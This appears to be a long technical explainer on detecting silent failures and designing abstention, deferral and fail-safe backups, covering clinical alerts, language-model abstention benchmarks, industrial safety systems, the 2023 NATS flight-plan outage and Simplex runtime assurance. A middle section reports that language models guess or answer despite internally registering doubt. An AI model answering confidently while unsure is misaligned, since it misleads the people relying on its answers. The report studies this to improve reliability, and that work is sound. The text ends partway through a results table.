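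If an alert fires 20 times a day on average, the probability that it stays silent for a whole day is exp(−20), or about 2 in a billion, so one silent day is strong evidence of a fault. An alert that fires twice a week on average has a 75% chance of being silent on any given day, so its silence has to last much longer before it suggests a fault.

| Average rate | Silence with a 5% probability | Silence with a 0.1% probability |
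|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 3.6 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 1 a day | 3 days | 6.9 days |
| 2 a week | 10.5 days | 24 days |
| 1 a month | 90 days | 207 days |

For an alert that fires once a month, test cases are clearly better than waiting three months for the silence to become suspicious.

The 5% level is too sensitive for monitoring many alerts. An alert that fires twice a week has about 104 gaps between firings each year, and about five of them will exceed 10.5 days by chance. A hospital with 201 such alerts would investigate about 1,000 false alarms a year. At the 0.1% level, it would investigate about 21 but take two weeks longer to detect each real failure.

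The formula also assumes that alerts are independent, but they often come in bursts. If 20 alerts a day arrive in an average of four bursts of five, the probability of a silent day rises from 2 in a billion to 1.8%, or about once every eight weeks. Hospital alerts fire less often at weekends, which Wright and colleagues allowed for in their estimates.

A check for silence would have missed the thyroid alert's malfunction, because the alert never stopped completely. It averaged about 20 alerts a day during the malfunction, compared with an expected 28. If the alerts were independent, a working system would produce 20 or fewer on about one day in 13, so one such day is weak evidence of a fault. But a working system would be very unlikely to produce only about 140 alerts in a week instead of 196. A method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) can detect this kind of fault by adding up the daily shortfalls.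 For example, it could ignore the first four missing alerts each day, add up the rest, and raise an alarm when the total reaches 40. With eight alerts missing each day, four would count towards the total, so the alarm would come after ten days.

The expected alert rate must come from a period when the alert was working. If the monitor recalculates it from the last few weeks, a slow decline in alerts will gradually lower the expected rate too, and the monitor may not detect the decline.

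Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tested six statistical methods, including one that looks for the date an alert's rate changed. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* reports that all six found the known malfunctions. Finding known malfunctions is easier than finding unknown ones. When researchers searched five years of data on 226 alerts in a commercial hospital system, they found 21 suspicious patterns. Four were real malfunctions, eight were false alarms, and the researchers couldn't classify the other nine.

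### When a learned model decides whether to alert

Some hospitals use machine learning to decide which alerts doctors see. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a model that suppressed some reminders about shingles vaccination during a six-week trial in 2019. Because the absence of a reminder was often intended, a fault was even harder to recognise. The developers recorded the daily number of alerts and the percentage that the model suppressed, so that staff could investigate unexpected changes in either.

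A learned model can also issue warnings at its usual rate but for the wrong patients. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* simulates a model that warns doctors when it predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall too low within 15 minutes. The simulation uses CUSUM to monitor the model's inputs and its prediction errors. A change in the inputs can reveal a faulty sensor or a different mix of patients, while growing errors can reveal that the model no longer fits the current patients.

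To monitor the errors, a hospital needs to know what happened to patients who did not trigger a warning as well as to those who did. This is fairly easy for blood pressure, which a monitor can measure 15 minutes later. It is harder for a program that flags urgent scans, because the hospital may not learn for months that an unflagged scan showed a tumour. It can find out sooner by having a radiologist read a random sample of the unflagged scans. If 1% of the unflagged scans should have been flagged, the radiologist has to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

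## How a system can report that it does not know

A program that flags urgent scans usually has two outputs, a flag or no flag, so it has to pick one even when a scan is almost unreadable. If it can also abstain, it can pass that scan to a person. This takes up the person's time, and the answer may come too late, so designers have to work out when abstaining is worthwhile.

### When abstaining costs less than answering

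The engineer C. K. Chow published the standard rule for when to abstain in 1970. A system should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − *d*, where *d* is the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for an error.

Suppose an error costs 100 and asking a person costs 5. If the system's best answer is correct with probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 100(1 − *p*). This is less than 5 only if *p* is above the threshold of 0.95.

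That calculation assumes the person always answers correctly and on time. If the person answers too late one time in five, perhaps because other requests are queued, and a late answer also costs 100, the threshold falls to 0.75. This is because asking now costs 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25. If the person also gets 10% of the timely answers wrong, asking costs 33 and the threshold falls to 0.67.

If the person is late half the time, the expected cost of asking is at least 55. A system with two possible answers should never abstain in that case, because its best answer is at least 50% likely to be right and so has an expected cost of at most 50. The same program should therefore abstain more often on a weekday, when a radiologist is nearby, than at night, when a reply may take hours. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of abstaining varies from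 case to case.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow assumed that the system has the true probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it doesn't need their exact values. If *d* is 0.2, the system gives an answer at a probability of 0.88 and also at 0.96, so it only has to determine whether the probability is above or below 0.8.

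Many models misjudge how likely they are to be right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors. For example, a model might be right only 85% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. With the original costs, each of those answers has an expected cost of 15, three times the cost of asking. Designers can correct this by comparing the model's confidence with its results on past cases, but the correction may stop working if the hospital buys a new scanner.

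Engineers can also measure how the error rate changes as the system answers more cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. To draw a risk-coverage curve, engineers sort test cases by confidence score, from highest to lowest, and calculate the risk at each level of coverage. The scores don't have to be true probabilities, as long as higher scores usually go with fewer errors.

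The table shows a made-up curve for 1,000 scans, with an error again costing 100.

| Coverage | Errors | Risk | Total cost if asking costs 5 | Total cost if asking costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 1% | 2,200 | 8,200 |
| 90% | 27 | 3% | 3,200 | 5,200 |
| 100% | 80 | 8% | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Of the three, 70% coverage is best when asking a person takes little effort, but 90% is better when the person often answers late. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek for minimising losses when staff can review only a fixed number of cases.

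The curve describes only cases like those in the test. If a new scanner produces images that the model misreads with high confidence, the error rate rises while the abstention rate stays the same. The hospital therefore still has to check a random sample of the cases that the program answered.

### Giving a set of possible answers

Conformal prediction, which some robots use to set the size of the area they avoid, can also produce a set of labels that probably includes the right one. Suppose a hospital has 99 past scans with known diagnoses and wants the set to include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time. It records the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis on each scan and finds the tenth lowest, say 0.15. For each new scan, the program lists every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives pneumonia 0.55, heart failure 0.30 and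 two other conditions less than 0.15 each, the set is "pneumonia or heart failure".

The 90% guarantee comes from ranking the probabilities that the model gives to the correct diagnoses of the old scans and the new one. If the new scan comes from the same source as the old ones, its probability is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The set leaves out the correct diagnosis only if that probability falls in the lowest ten places. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets.

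The 90% figure may not hold after a change of scanner or patients, because the new scans may no longer rank like the old ones. It is also an average, so the set could include the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up four-fifths of the total, but for only 70% of the rest.

A set with two labels can still make the right action clear. A driverless car that can't tell whether an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist should brake either way. But pneumonia and heart failure need different treatments, so a set containing both leaves the doctor with a decision to make.

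### Learning when a person would do better

Chow's rule uses one penalty for asking a person, but people are better at some cases than others. In learning to defer, engineers train a model on correct answers and people's past decisions, so that it hands over the cases where a person is more likely to be right. For example, the model should keep blurred images if it is right on 70% of them and people are right on 60%. If people are right on 99% of another kind of image, the model should hand those over even when its confidence is 90%.

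Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a simple system of this kind to decide whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The model scored each photograph from 0 to 1, and the system handed those with scores between two limits to people. They tried many pairs of limits and chose the pair that made the model and people most accurate together without exceeding a set number of handovers.

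On their test data, the model was 97.2% accurate and individual people were 96.1%. Always choosing correctly between the two would have given 99.4%. The researchers chose to hand over about 1% of photographs. The model was right on only 57.7% of these, compared with 97.8% of the rest.

They estimated that people would spend at most three hours a month on the photographs, instead of 302 hours. The 302 hours appears to assume ten seconds for every photograph, although they estimated about one second for an easy one. If easy photographs take one second, checking everything would take roughly 33 hours, so the saving is still large but much smaller than they estimated.

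A system like this relies on people performing as they did in the past. New or tired staff may do worse, and people may behave differently when they know the model has abstained on a case.

### Why language models guess

Language models often answer questions when they should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that one cause is the way developers score them. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

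They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if *p* is greater than *t*. It is Chow's rule with *d* = 1 − *t*.

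A model also has to recognise that it doesn't know, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues argue that models will make some errors after their initial training even if all the training text is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage, because nothing else in the text would help it work them out.

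*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about events after the model's training. Responses that expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing counted as abstentions.

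Larger models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They often made up the missing information, and giving one of them more time to reason improved its accuracy but not its abstention. Instructions describing when to abstain helped. The study included GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, so the figures don't show how current models perform.

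Some models detect a problem with a question but answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of doubt in the reasoning of models that then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not, and *TRAPSBench* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that interpret images. Training may narrow this gap. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that discouraging needlessly long reasoning during training helps, which would also reduce delays.

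### How current models compare

Some newer models make far fewer wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge launched in October 2026, measures a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered in part. The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The lowest rate on the first version, released in November 2025, was 28%, according to Artificial Analysis. The questions have changed since then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

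A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining almost everything, so the test also has a net score that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46, although Fable had the highest accuracy. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, the published figures imply roughly these results:

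| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or answered in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Whether Carbon or Fable is better depends on what happens when the model declines to answer. If a wrong answer costs 100 and asking a person costs 5, Carbon costs under 700 per 100 questions and Fable about 2,250. If nobody can answer in time, a declined question also costs 100, so Carbon costs about 4,100 and Fable 3,200.

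A model that abstains often may not be abstaining on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the correct option. When the correct option was present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing that option raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models.

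Astra's abstention rate rose the most when no correct option was listed, from 63% to about 74%. If half the questions lacked a correct option, an abstention from Astra would raise the probability that a given question was one of them from 50% to only 54%. Some of its abstentions on the other questions may have been justified, since a model can be unable to identify the correct answer even when it is listed.

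### Telling a model how sure it must be

Chow's rule would be easy to apply if a model could reliably follow an instruction to answer only when it is at least 95% sure. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested such instructions on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points instead of increasing it.

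Without the line, up to 40% of a model's decisions were inconsistent, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The models scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Larger models seem to respond more to a stated threshold. Moon cites a later study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that when one model, Gemma 27B, was given no threshold, it abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When it was given a threshold, its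 decisions to abstain depended on its confidence, but less than they should have.

A more reliable method is to have ordinary software compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't make the system answer more questions. The software still needs good confidence estimates. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than adding the "I abstain" line.

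### Malformed answers, contradictions and retries

A program that receives a model's output has to recognise an abstention, which is difficult if the model writes freely. *TRAPSBench* counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer, because it gives a direction, and "neither" as an abstention if the question offered only two options. Kirichenko and colleagues used another language model to make such judgements. It was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked, so an automated system that relied on it would misread about one response in eight.

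It is safer to require one field that contains either "answer" or "abstain" and another that contains the answer. The receiving program can then treat anything other than a valid answer as an abstention, including a missing field, an unknown label, or a reply marked "abstain" that also gives a dose. It can't detect every contradiction, because a model's reasoning may include doubt that doesn't appear in the fields. Counting that doubt as an abstention is only a partial solution, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that it also produced more needless abstentions.

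The program can also ask again. If 2% of replies are malformed and each failure is independent, one retry reduces this to 0.04%. But if something in the input causes the failure, such as a character that breaks the format, the retry will probably fail too. Retries take time, so the program should start the fallback once there isn't enough time left for another attempt.

Repeating a question can reveal uncertainty if the answers differ. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for one author's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. But consistent answers aren't necessarily right. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one, the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, so a majority vote would have been wrong. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. For this question, a few lines of code would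 count the letters correctly every time.

### Fault signals from industrial sensors

Industrial control systems often attach a status of Good, Uncertain or Bad to each measured value. If a temperature of 80°C has a Bad status, the controller should not use it. If the status is Uncertain, the controller might compare the value with a reading from another sensor. Keeping the status separate from the value prevents a program from processing a fault as a measurement.

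Many older connections have no separate signal for a sensor's status. The sensor sends its reading as an electric current, from 4 milliamps (mA) for the bottom of the range to 20 mA for the top. Because the lowest reading is 4 mA, a cut wire is easy to recognise, since it carries no current. A faulty sensor could still send a plausible current. Instrumentation Tools explains that manufacturers signalled faults with different currents, such as 3.6 or 3.75 mA.

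NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, standardised these levels in its recommendation NE 43. The table converts them for a sensor that measures from 0 to 100°C.

| Current | Meaning under NE 43 | Temperature if the controller treats it as a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6 mA | Fault | Below −2.5°C |
| 3.8 to 20.5 mA | Measurement, including slightly out of range | −1.3 to 103.1°C |
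| Above 21 mA | Fault | Above 106.3°C |

The measuring limits come from Electrical Volt (2022), an engineering blog, and the fault levels come from a Texas Instruments data sheet. The gaps between the limits and the fault levels help stop small electrical errors from turning a high reading into a fault signal. According to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), the latest edition adds a safety margin for detecting the signals and covers how a device behaves during startup.

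A sensor can use the fault signal when it is working but can't measure properly. Vaisala's *Default mA output value*, part of the manual for an instrument that measures the concentration of liquids, lists a coated prism as one trigger for the signal. The electronics still work, but the coating prevents a valid measurement, so the signal is close to an abstention.

The signal can still be ambiguous. ICS Schneider, a supplier of pressure sensors, warns that 21 mA may mean either a fault or a pressure above the measuring range. A Vaisala instrument outputs 3.6 mA both after a serious fault and when the reading is far outside the range. If a temperature sensor did the same in extreme heat, a controller that didn't recognise fault signals would read 3.6 mA as −2.5°C and might turn the heating up.

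### How people respond when a system abstains

Estimates of how well a person and a model will work together often assume that the person decides as they would without the model. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 people recruited online. Each person judged whether there was an animal in each of 80 photographs that the model had handed over. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw the model's prediction and whether they were told that it had handed over the decision.

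People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message made people concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction reduced accuracy, especially when the prediction was wrong. On photographs the model got wrong, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, while the other groups were right about 50% of the time, the level expected from guessing.

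A study of doctors and other clinicians had a less encouraging result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians nine written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians had no AI help with the first three cases. For the other six, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead.

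The table gives the results for the conditions where the AI's prediction was likely to mislead.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that they gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstaining prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians may have taken the abstention to mean that the AI had found no disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have given too much weight to the conditions that still had visible predictions. In the animal study, each photograph had only one question, so no other predictions could distract people.

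Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before, and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, so the study can't separate these effects.

The abstentions in this study were better than a real system's would be, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, whereas a real system would let some through. Most of the predictions they hid were wrong. The cases without AI always came first, and the study used written cases, which lack the pressure of a hospital ward.

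These results affect the threshold in Chow's rule. Suppose asking a clinician carries a fixed loss of 5 and an error carries a loss of 100. If the clinician is right 62% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 43 and the threshold is 0.57. If the clinician is right 55% of the time, the expected loss is 50 and the threshold is 0.50. Designers should therefore measure how well people decide after an abstention, instead of using their accuracy when they work alone.

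### Who receives the abstentions

One objection to abstention is that it gives people the cases they also find hardest. In the animal study, people who didn't see the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Handing over the photographs the model got wrong achieved almost nothing, because people did about as well as guessing on them.

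Abstention can also be unfair. A model usually has less data about small groups of patients, so it may be less confident about them and abstain more often. Suppose it abstains on 5% of patients in one group and 25% in another. If people respond too late to one abstention in five, 1% of the first group and 5% of the second will get a late decision.

Supporters reply that a forced answer could be worse, because a model that is unsure about a group will often be wrong about it. Making the abstention rates equal would either produce more errors in the smaller group or send staff easy cases from the larger one. This is a good argument if a person can decide the extra cases better and in time. Otherwise, the smaller group waits longer for no benefit.

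Learning to defer partly addresses both objections, because it hands people the cases they are good at rather than every case the model finds hard. Bondi and colleagues cite work by Madras and colleagues that uses this method to improve fairness as well as accuracy. But the system has to learn how well people decide the smaller group's cases, and it may have few past decisions to learn from.

Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. In conformal prediction, this restores the 90% guarantee for each group, usually by giving the less familiar group larger sets. With fewer than nine past cases from a group, the method can guarantee 90% only by listing every possible answer. Even with more data, a doctor may learn little from a set that contains most of the possible diagnoses.

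When neither the model nor a person can decide from the available data, asking a person to review it again won't help much. The system needs new information, such as a second scan from another angle, or an action that is acceptable whatever the answer is.

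## Safe states and backups in industrial plants and software services

When neither a model nor a person can determine which answer is right, a system needs an action that is acceptable either way. In most process plants, such as refineries and power stations, that action is to shut down. Engineers design the equipment to shut down even if the part that should trigger the shutdown has failed. Many software services have no equally safe action, because stopping them harms their users.

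### Shutting down when the power fails

If the water in a gas-fired boiler runs low, the flames can overheat the metal until it bursts, so the safety system has to shut off the gas in time. A spring pushes the gas valve towards its closed position, and an electromagnet holds it open while current flows. The safety system closes the valve by cutting the current. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip, where a trip is an automatic shutdown. A broken wire, a blown fuse or a power cut also stops the current, so these failures close the valve even if nobody detects them.

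Some silent failures remain. A valve that has stood open for a year may be stuck, and a relay whose contacts have welded together keeps supplying current after the safety system signals it to stop. Plants test for these faults regularly, for example by moving the valve part of the way and back.

Some protective actions should not start when the power fails. A fire system that floods a room with carbon dioxide can suffocate the people inside, so it usually needs current to release the gas. But a cut wire would then disable the system without warning. Designers therefore run a small current through the wire constantly, like a heartbeat signal, and an alarm sounds if it stops.

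The boiler's ordinary controller adjusts the gas and water from second to second. If the protection ran on the same computer, a freeze that left the gas fully open would also disable the shutdown. A plant therefore has a separate safety system with its own level sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve, which intervenes only when the water falls to the trip point. All three parts must be separate from the controller's. If both systems used the same level sensor, for example, and it stuck at "normal", the controller could let the boiler run dry without the safety system tripping.

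### Four responses to a missing value

Controllers in industrial plants commonly respond in one of four ways when a reading stops arriving or comes with a status code that marks it as bad.

| Response | When it works | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Stopping leads to a lasting safe state | Other people depend on the output, or stopping creates a hazard |
| Hold the last value | The gap is short compared with how fast the process can change | Conditions change while the value stays the same |
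| Substitute a default | Errors in one direction are clearly safer | Both directions do harm, or the default looks like a real reading |
| Switch to manual control | An operator is watching, has another source of information and has time to act | Nobody notices the switch |

Suppose a boiler takes in 10 kilograms of water a second and gives off 10 kilograms of steam a second when its controller loses the level reading. If the controller holds the last value, it keeps adding 10 kilograms a second. Demand for steam then rises to 15 kilograms a second, the most the boiler can supply. If there are 600 kilograms of water between the normal level and the trip point, the water falls to the trip point in two minutes. Holding the value for 20 seconds is safe, but holding it indefinitely leaves the safety system as the only protection.

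A default has a different weakness, which is that the assumed value may be wrong. If the controller treats a missing water-level reading as "low", it adds water, which can overfill the boiler and carry water into a turbine. If it treats the reading as "high", it cuts the water supply and the boiler may run dry. If it treats the reading as "normal", it corrects nothing, and the screen shows a normal level.

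Switching to manual usually leaves the valves where they were, so until the operator acts, it has the same effect as holding the last value. A trip protects the boiler best, but a hospital that uses the steam loses its supply, and restarting puts the boiler through conditions in which it rarely runs.

The responses work better in sequence. The controller could hold the last value for 20 seconds, then sound an alarm and hand the valves to the operator, and trip if nobody has responded after another minute. That leaves 40 of the 120 seconds in reserve.

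### How many sensors should agree

A safety system can fail to trip in an emergency or trip when nothing is wrong, and adding sensors can make one failure less likely and the other more likely. Suppose a channel (a sensor with its wiring and logic) fails to trip in 1% of emergencies and trips falsely on 1% of normal days. Real equipment should trip falsely far less often, but round figures make the comparison easier.

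| Arrangement | Silent in an emergency | False trip on a normal day |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two: either channel can trip the plant | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two-out-of-two: both channels must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two-out-of-three: any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

One-out-of-two stays silent only if both channels do, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. It avoids a false trip only if both channels avoid one, so the probability of a false trip is 1 − 0.99². Two-out-of-three goes wrong when at least two channels do:

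3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

A boiler that runs every day would have about seven false trips a year with one-out-of-two voting, and one every nine years with two-out-of-three voting. This is why plants often pay for a third channel.

The vote also needs a rule for a channel that has stopped sending a reading. If the missing reading counts as a vote to trip, either of the other two channels can shut the plant down alone, so the system performs like a one-out-of-two vote. If it counts as "normal", the other two must agree, and the chance that the system fails to trip in an emergency rises from 0.03% to 1.99%. A programmer who fills in missing readings with a normal value could make this change without noticing.

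These calculations assume that channels fail independently, but a technician may set all the sensors wrongly, or the same deposit may block all their pipes. If 5% of each channel's silent failures come from causes that affect every channel at once, those causes account for 5% of 1%, or 0.05%.

| Arrangement | Silence from separate failures | Silence from shared causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.95% | 0.05% | 1% |
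| One-out-of-two | 0.009% | 0.05% | 0.059% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.027% | 0.05% | 0.077% |

Shared causes now account for most of the remaining failures. Because of them, a second channel makes silence about 17 times rarer instead of 100 times, and no number of extra channels can bring the total below 0.05%. Expanding the one-out-of-two arrangement to three channels, any one of which can trip the plant, lowers the total only from 0.059% to 0.050%. Keeping two channels but halving the shared failures, for example by having different technicians set each sensor, lowers it to 0.035%.

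The 5% is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. Engineers often estimate it by scoring the design against a checklist, so the totals are less certain than they look.

Channels can share causes of false trips as well. With de-energise-to-trip, losing a common power supply makes all three channels vote to trip.

### The backup that stopped on the same flight plan

Identical software is an especially strong shared cause of failure, because every copy makes the same mistake when given the same input. Liu and Ma, writing about digital control systems in nuclear plants, identify software faults common to all copies as the main shared-cause concern. They identify building the copies to different designs as the established defence (cited in *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026).

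The UK's air traffic system had no such defence on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday. A program called FPRSA-R takes each flight plan, works out the part of the route in UK airspace and passes it to the controllers. A backup copy ran on separate hardware with its own power supply. An independent panel traced the failure in its report for the Civil Aviation Authority, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

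At 08:32, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added them. The third candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL was in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the program calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

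The program detected that this was impossible and disconnected itself so that controllers would not receive corrupt data. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself. All automatic processing had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

The program had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without causing a delay, according to NATS, the company that runs the system. Both copies ran the same software, so any plan that stopped the first would also stop the second. If their failures had been independent, and each copy had failed on one plan in 15 million, both would have failed on the same plan about once in 75 million years. The separate hardware and power supply protected against other faults.

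The panel found that the flight plan involved in the Nats failure complied fully with the international standard, so a stricter format check would have let it through. Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process* instead attributes the failure to an incorrectly formatted flight plan.

The remaining fallback was for staff to type in the plans. Manual entry was meant for correcting the few plans that the program normally rejects, so the main control centre had only seven terminals for it. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, while the program handled about 800 an hour in a busy period. Without limits on departures, the backlog would have grown by about 740 plans an hour.

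NATS says the program was right to shut down. The panel found no safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, and about three-quarters of planned flights still operated. But the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million. So a shutdown that was fail-safe for controllers was still a failure of the whole service for passengers.

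The program could have protected the controllers with much less disruption by setting aside the one plan that stopped it. There was some justification for stopping the primary, because a program that meets an unexpected error may have corrupted its other data too. The backup did not have this problem when it took over, so it could have started with the next plan and sent the one that stopped the primary to a person. Many message-handling programs do this by moving an item to a separate queue after it has failed a set number of times.

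Even engineers found this difficult because the program's log did not show which plan had caused the error. NATS also found that some unprocessed data was outside the queue that staff could pause, and that calling the supplier earlier would probably have sped up the repair. Automatic processing resumed at 14:32, six hours after it stopped.

A backup built to a different design might have helped here. NATS's requirements included logic that would have handled the plan, but the manufacturer left it out of the code by mistake. A second manufacturer would have had a good chance of including it. Different designs offer less protection when the mistake is in the requirements, because both manufacturers then build it into their programs.

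### A simple backup for a complex controller

A plant can also keep running on a backup that is deliberately simpler than the main controller. Grosvenor and colleagues describe this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, and credit it to Sha (2001). A complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the plant, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified controller if the plant approaches the edge of its safe range. Aerospace engineers use the same idea and call it runtime assurance. The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use it to limit the behaviour of aircraft functions that are too complex to verify completely.

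The decision module has to switch while the backup can still recover. Suppose a learned model controls the heating of a chemical tank that must stay below 100°C. At full power, the tank warms by up to 0.5°C a second. The module checks the temperature every 2 seconds, and the backup takes 4 seconds to turn off the heat and open the cooling valve. Heat stored in the walls can then raise the temperature by another 4°C. The module should therefore switch at

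100 − 0.5 × (2 + 4) − 4 = 93°C

If the temperature is just below 93°C at one check, it can be almost 94°C at the next. It can then reach 96°C before the cooling starts and almost 100°C before it falls. At every check, either the backup takes over in time or the tank will still be recoverable at the next check. This holds whatever the model does between checks, so engineers can prove the tank is safe without knowing how the model works.

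This also covers a model that stops responding. The calculation already assumes full heating, so the plant can keep applying the model's last command until the tank reaches 93°C. This is safe because something independent limits how long it can continue. A watchdog may still be worthwhile, since a silent model could leave the tank too cold to be useful without the temperature reaching the limit.

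The proof applies only when its assumptions hold. If the tank is half empty and warms by 1°C a second, switching at 93°C could let it reach 103°C. The backup must also be working, so the module needs to check that cooling water is available before relying on it. And if the model and the module use the same thermometer and its reading sticks at 90°C, neither will detect that the tank is overheating.

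The model could regain control only when the tank is below 85°C and the model has produced valid commands for a minute. If it regained control as soon as the tank fell below 93°C, it could heat the tank to 93°C again within seconds, and control would keep passing between the model and the backup. Thermostats use the same kind of gap between thresholds, called hysteresis, to avoid clicking on and off. From 85°C, the tank needs at least 16 seconds to reach 93°C, so the gap slows the switching but doesn't prevent it. After three switches in an hour, the backup should keep control until an engineer has found the cause.

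When the model takes back control, it also has to start from the current valve positions. If it resumes from the positions it last chose, the heating may jump.

### Counting how often the fallback is used

If a plant needs its backup every hour, the system may be bad even if the backup always works. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) therefore propose counting fallbacks as well as collisions. In their design, a learned model ranks a robot's possible movements, and a fixed set of rules, called a shield, removes the unsafe ones. One rule requires that the robot can still make a tested emergency stop at the end of each movement, the same condition as in the tank example.

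If no movement passes, the robot tries four fallbacks in order. It stops, reverses to the last position from which it had a safe movement, looks for new movements, and finally asks a person to take control. Moving to the next fallback must mean that the robot still can't continue, not that the previous fallback failed, since the robot should always be able to stop.

The authors, who work for a robotics company, tested the design in a simulator with 600 attempts at tasks for each version.

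| Version | Completed the task | Collided | Got stuck | Used a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield or ranking | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
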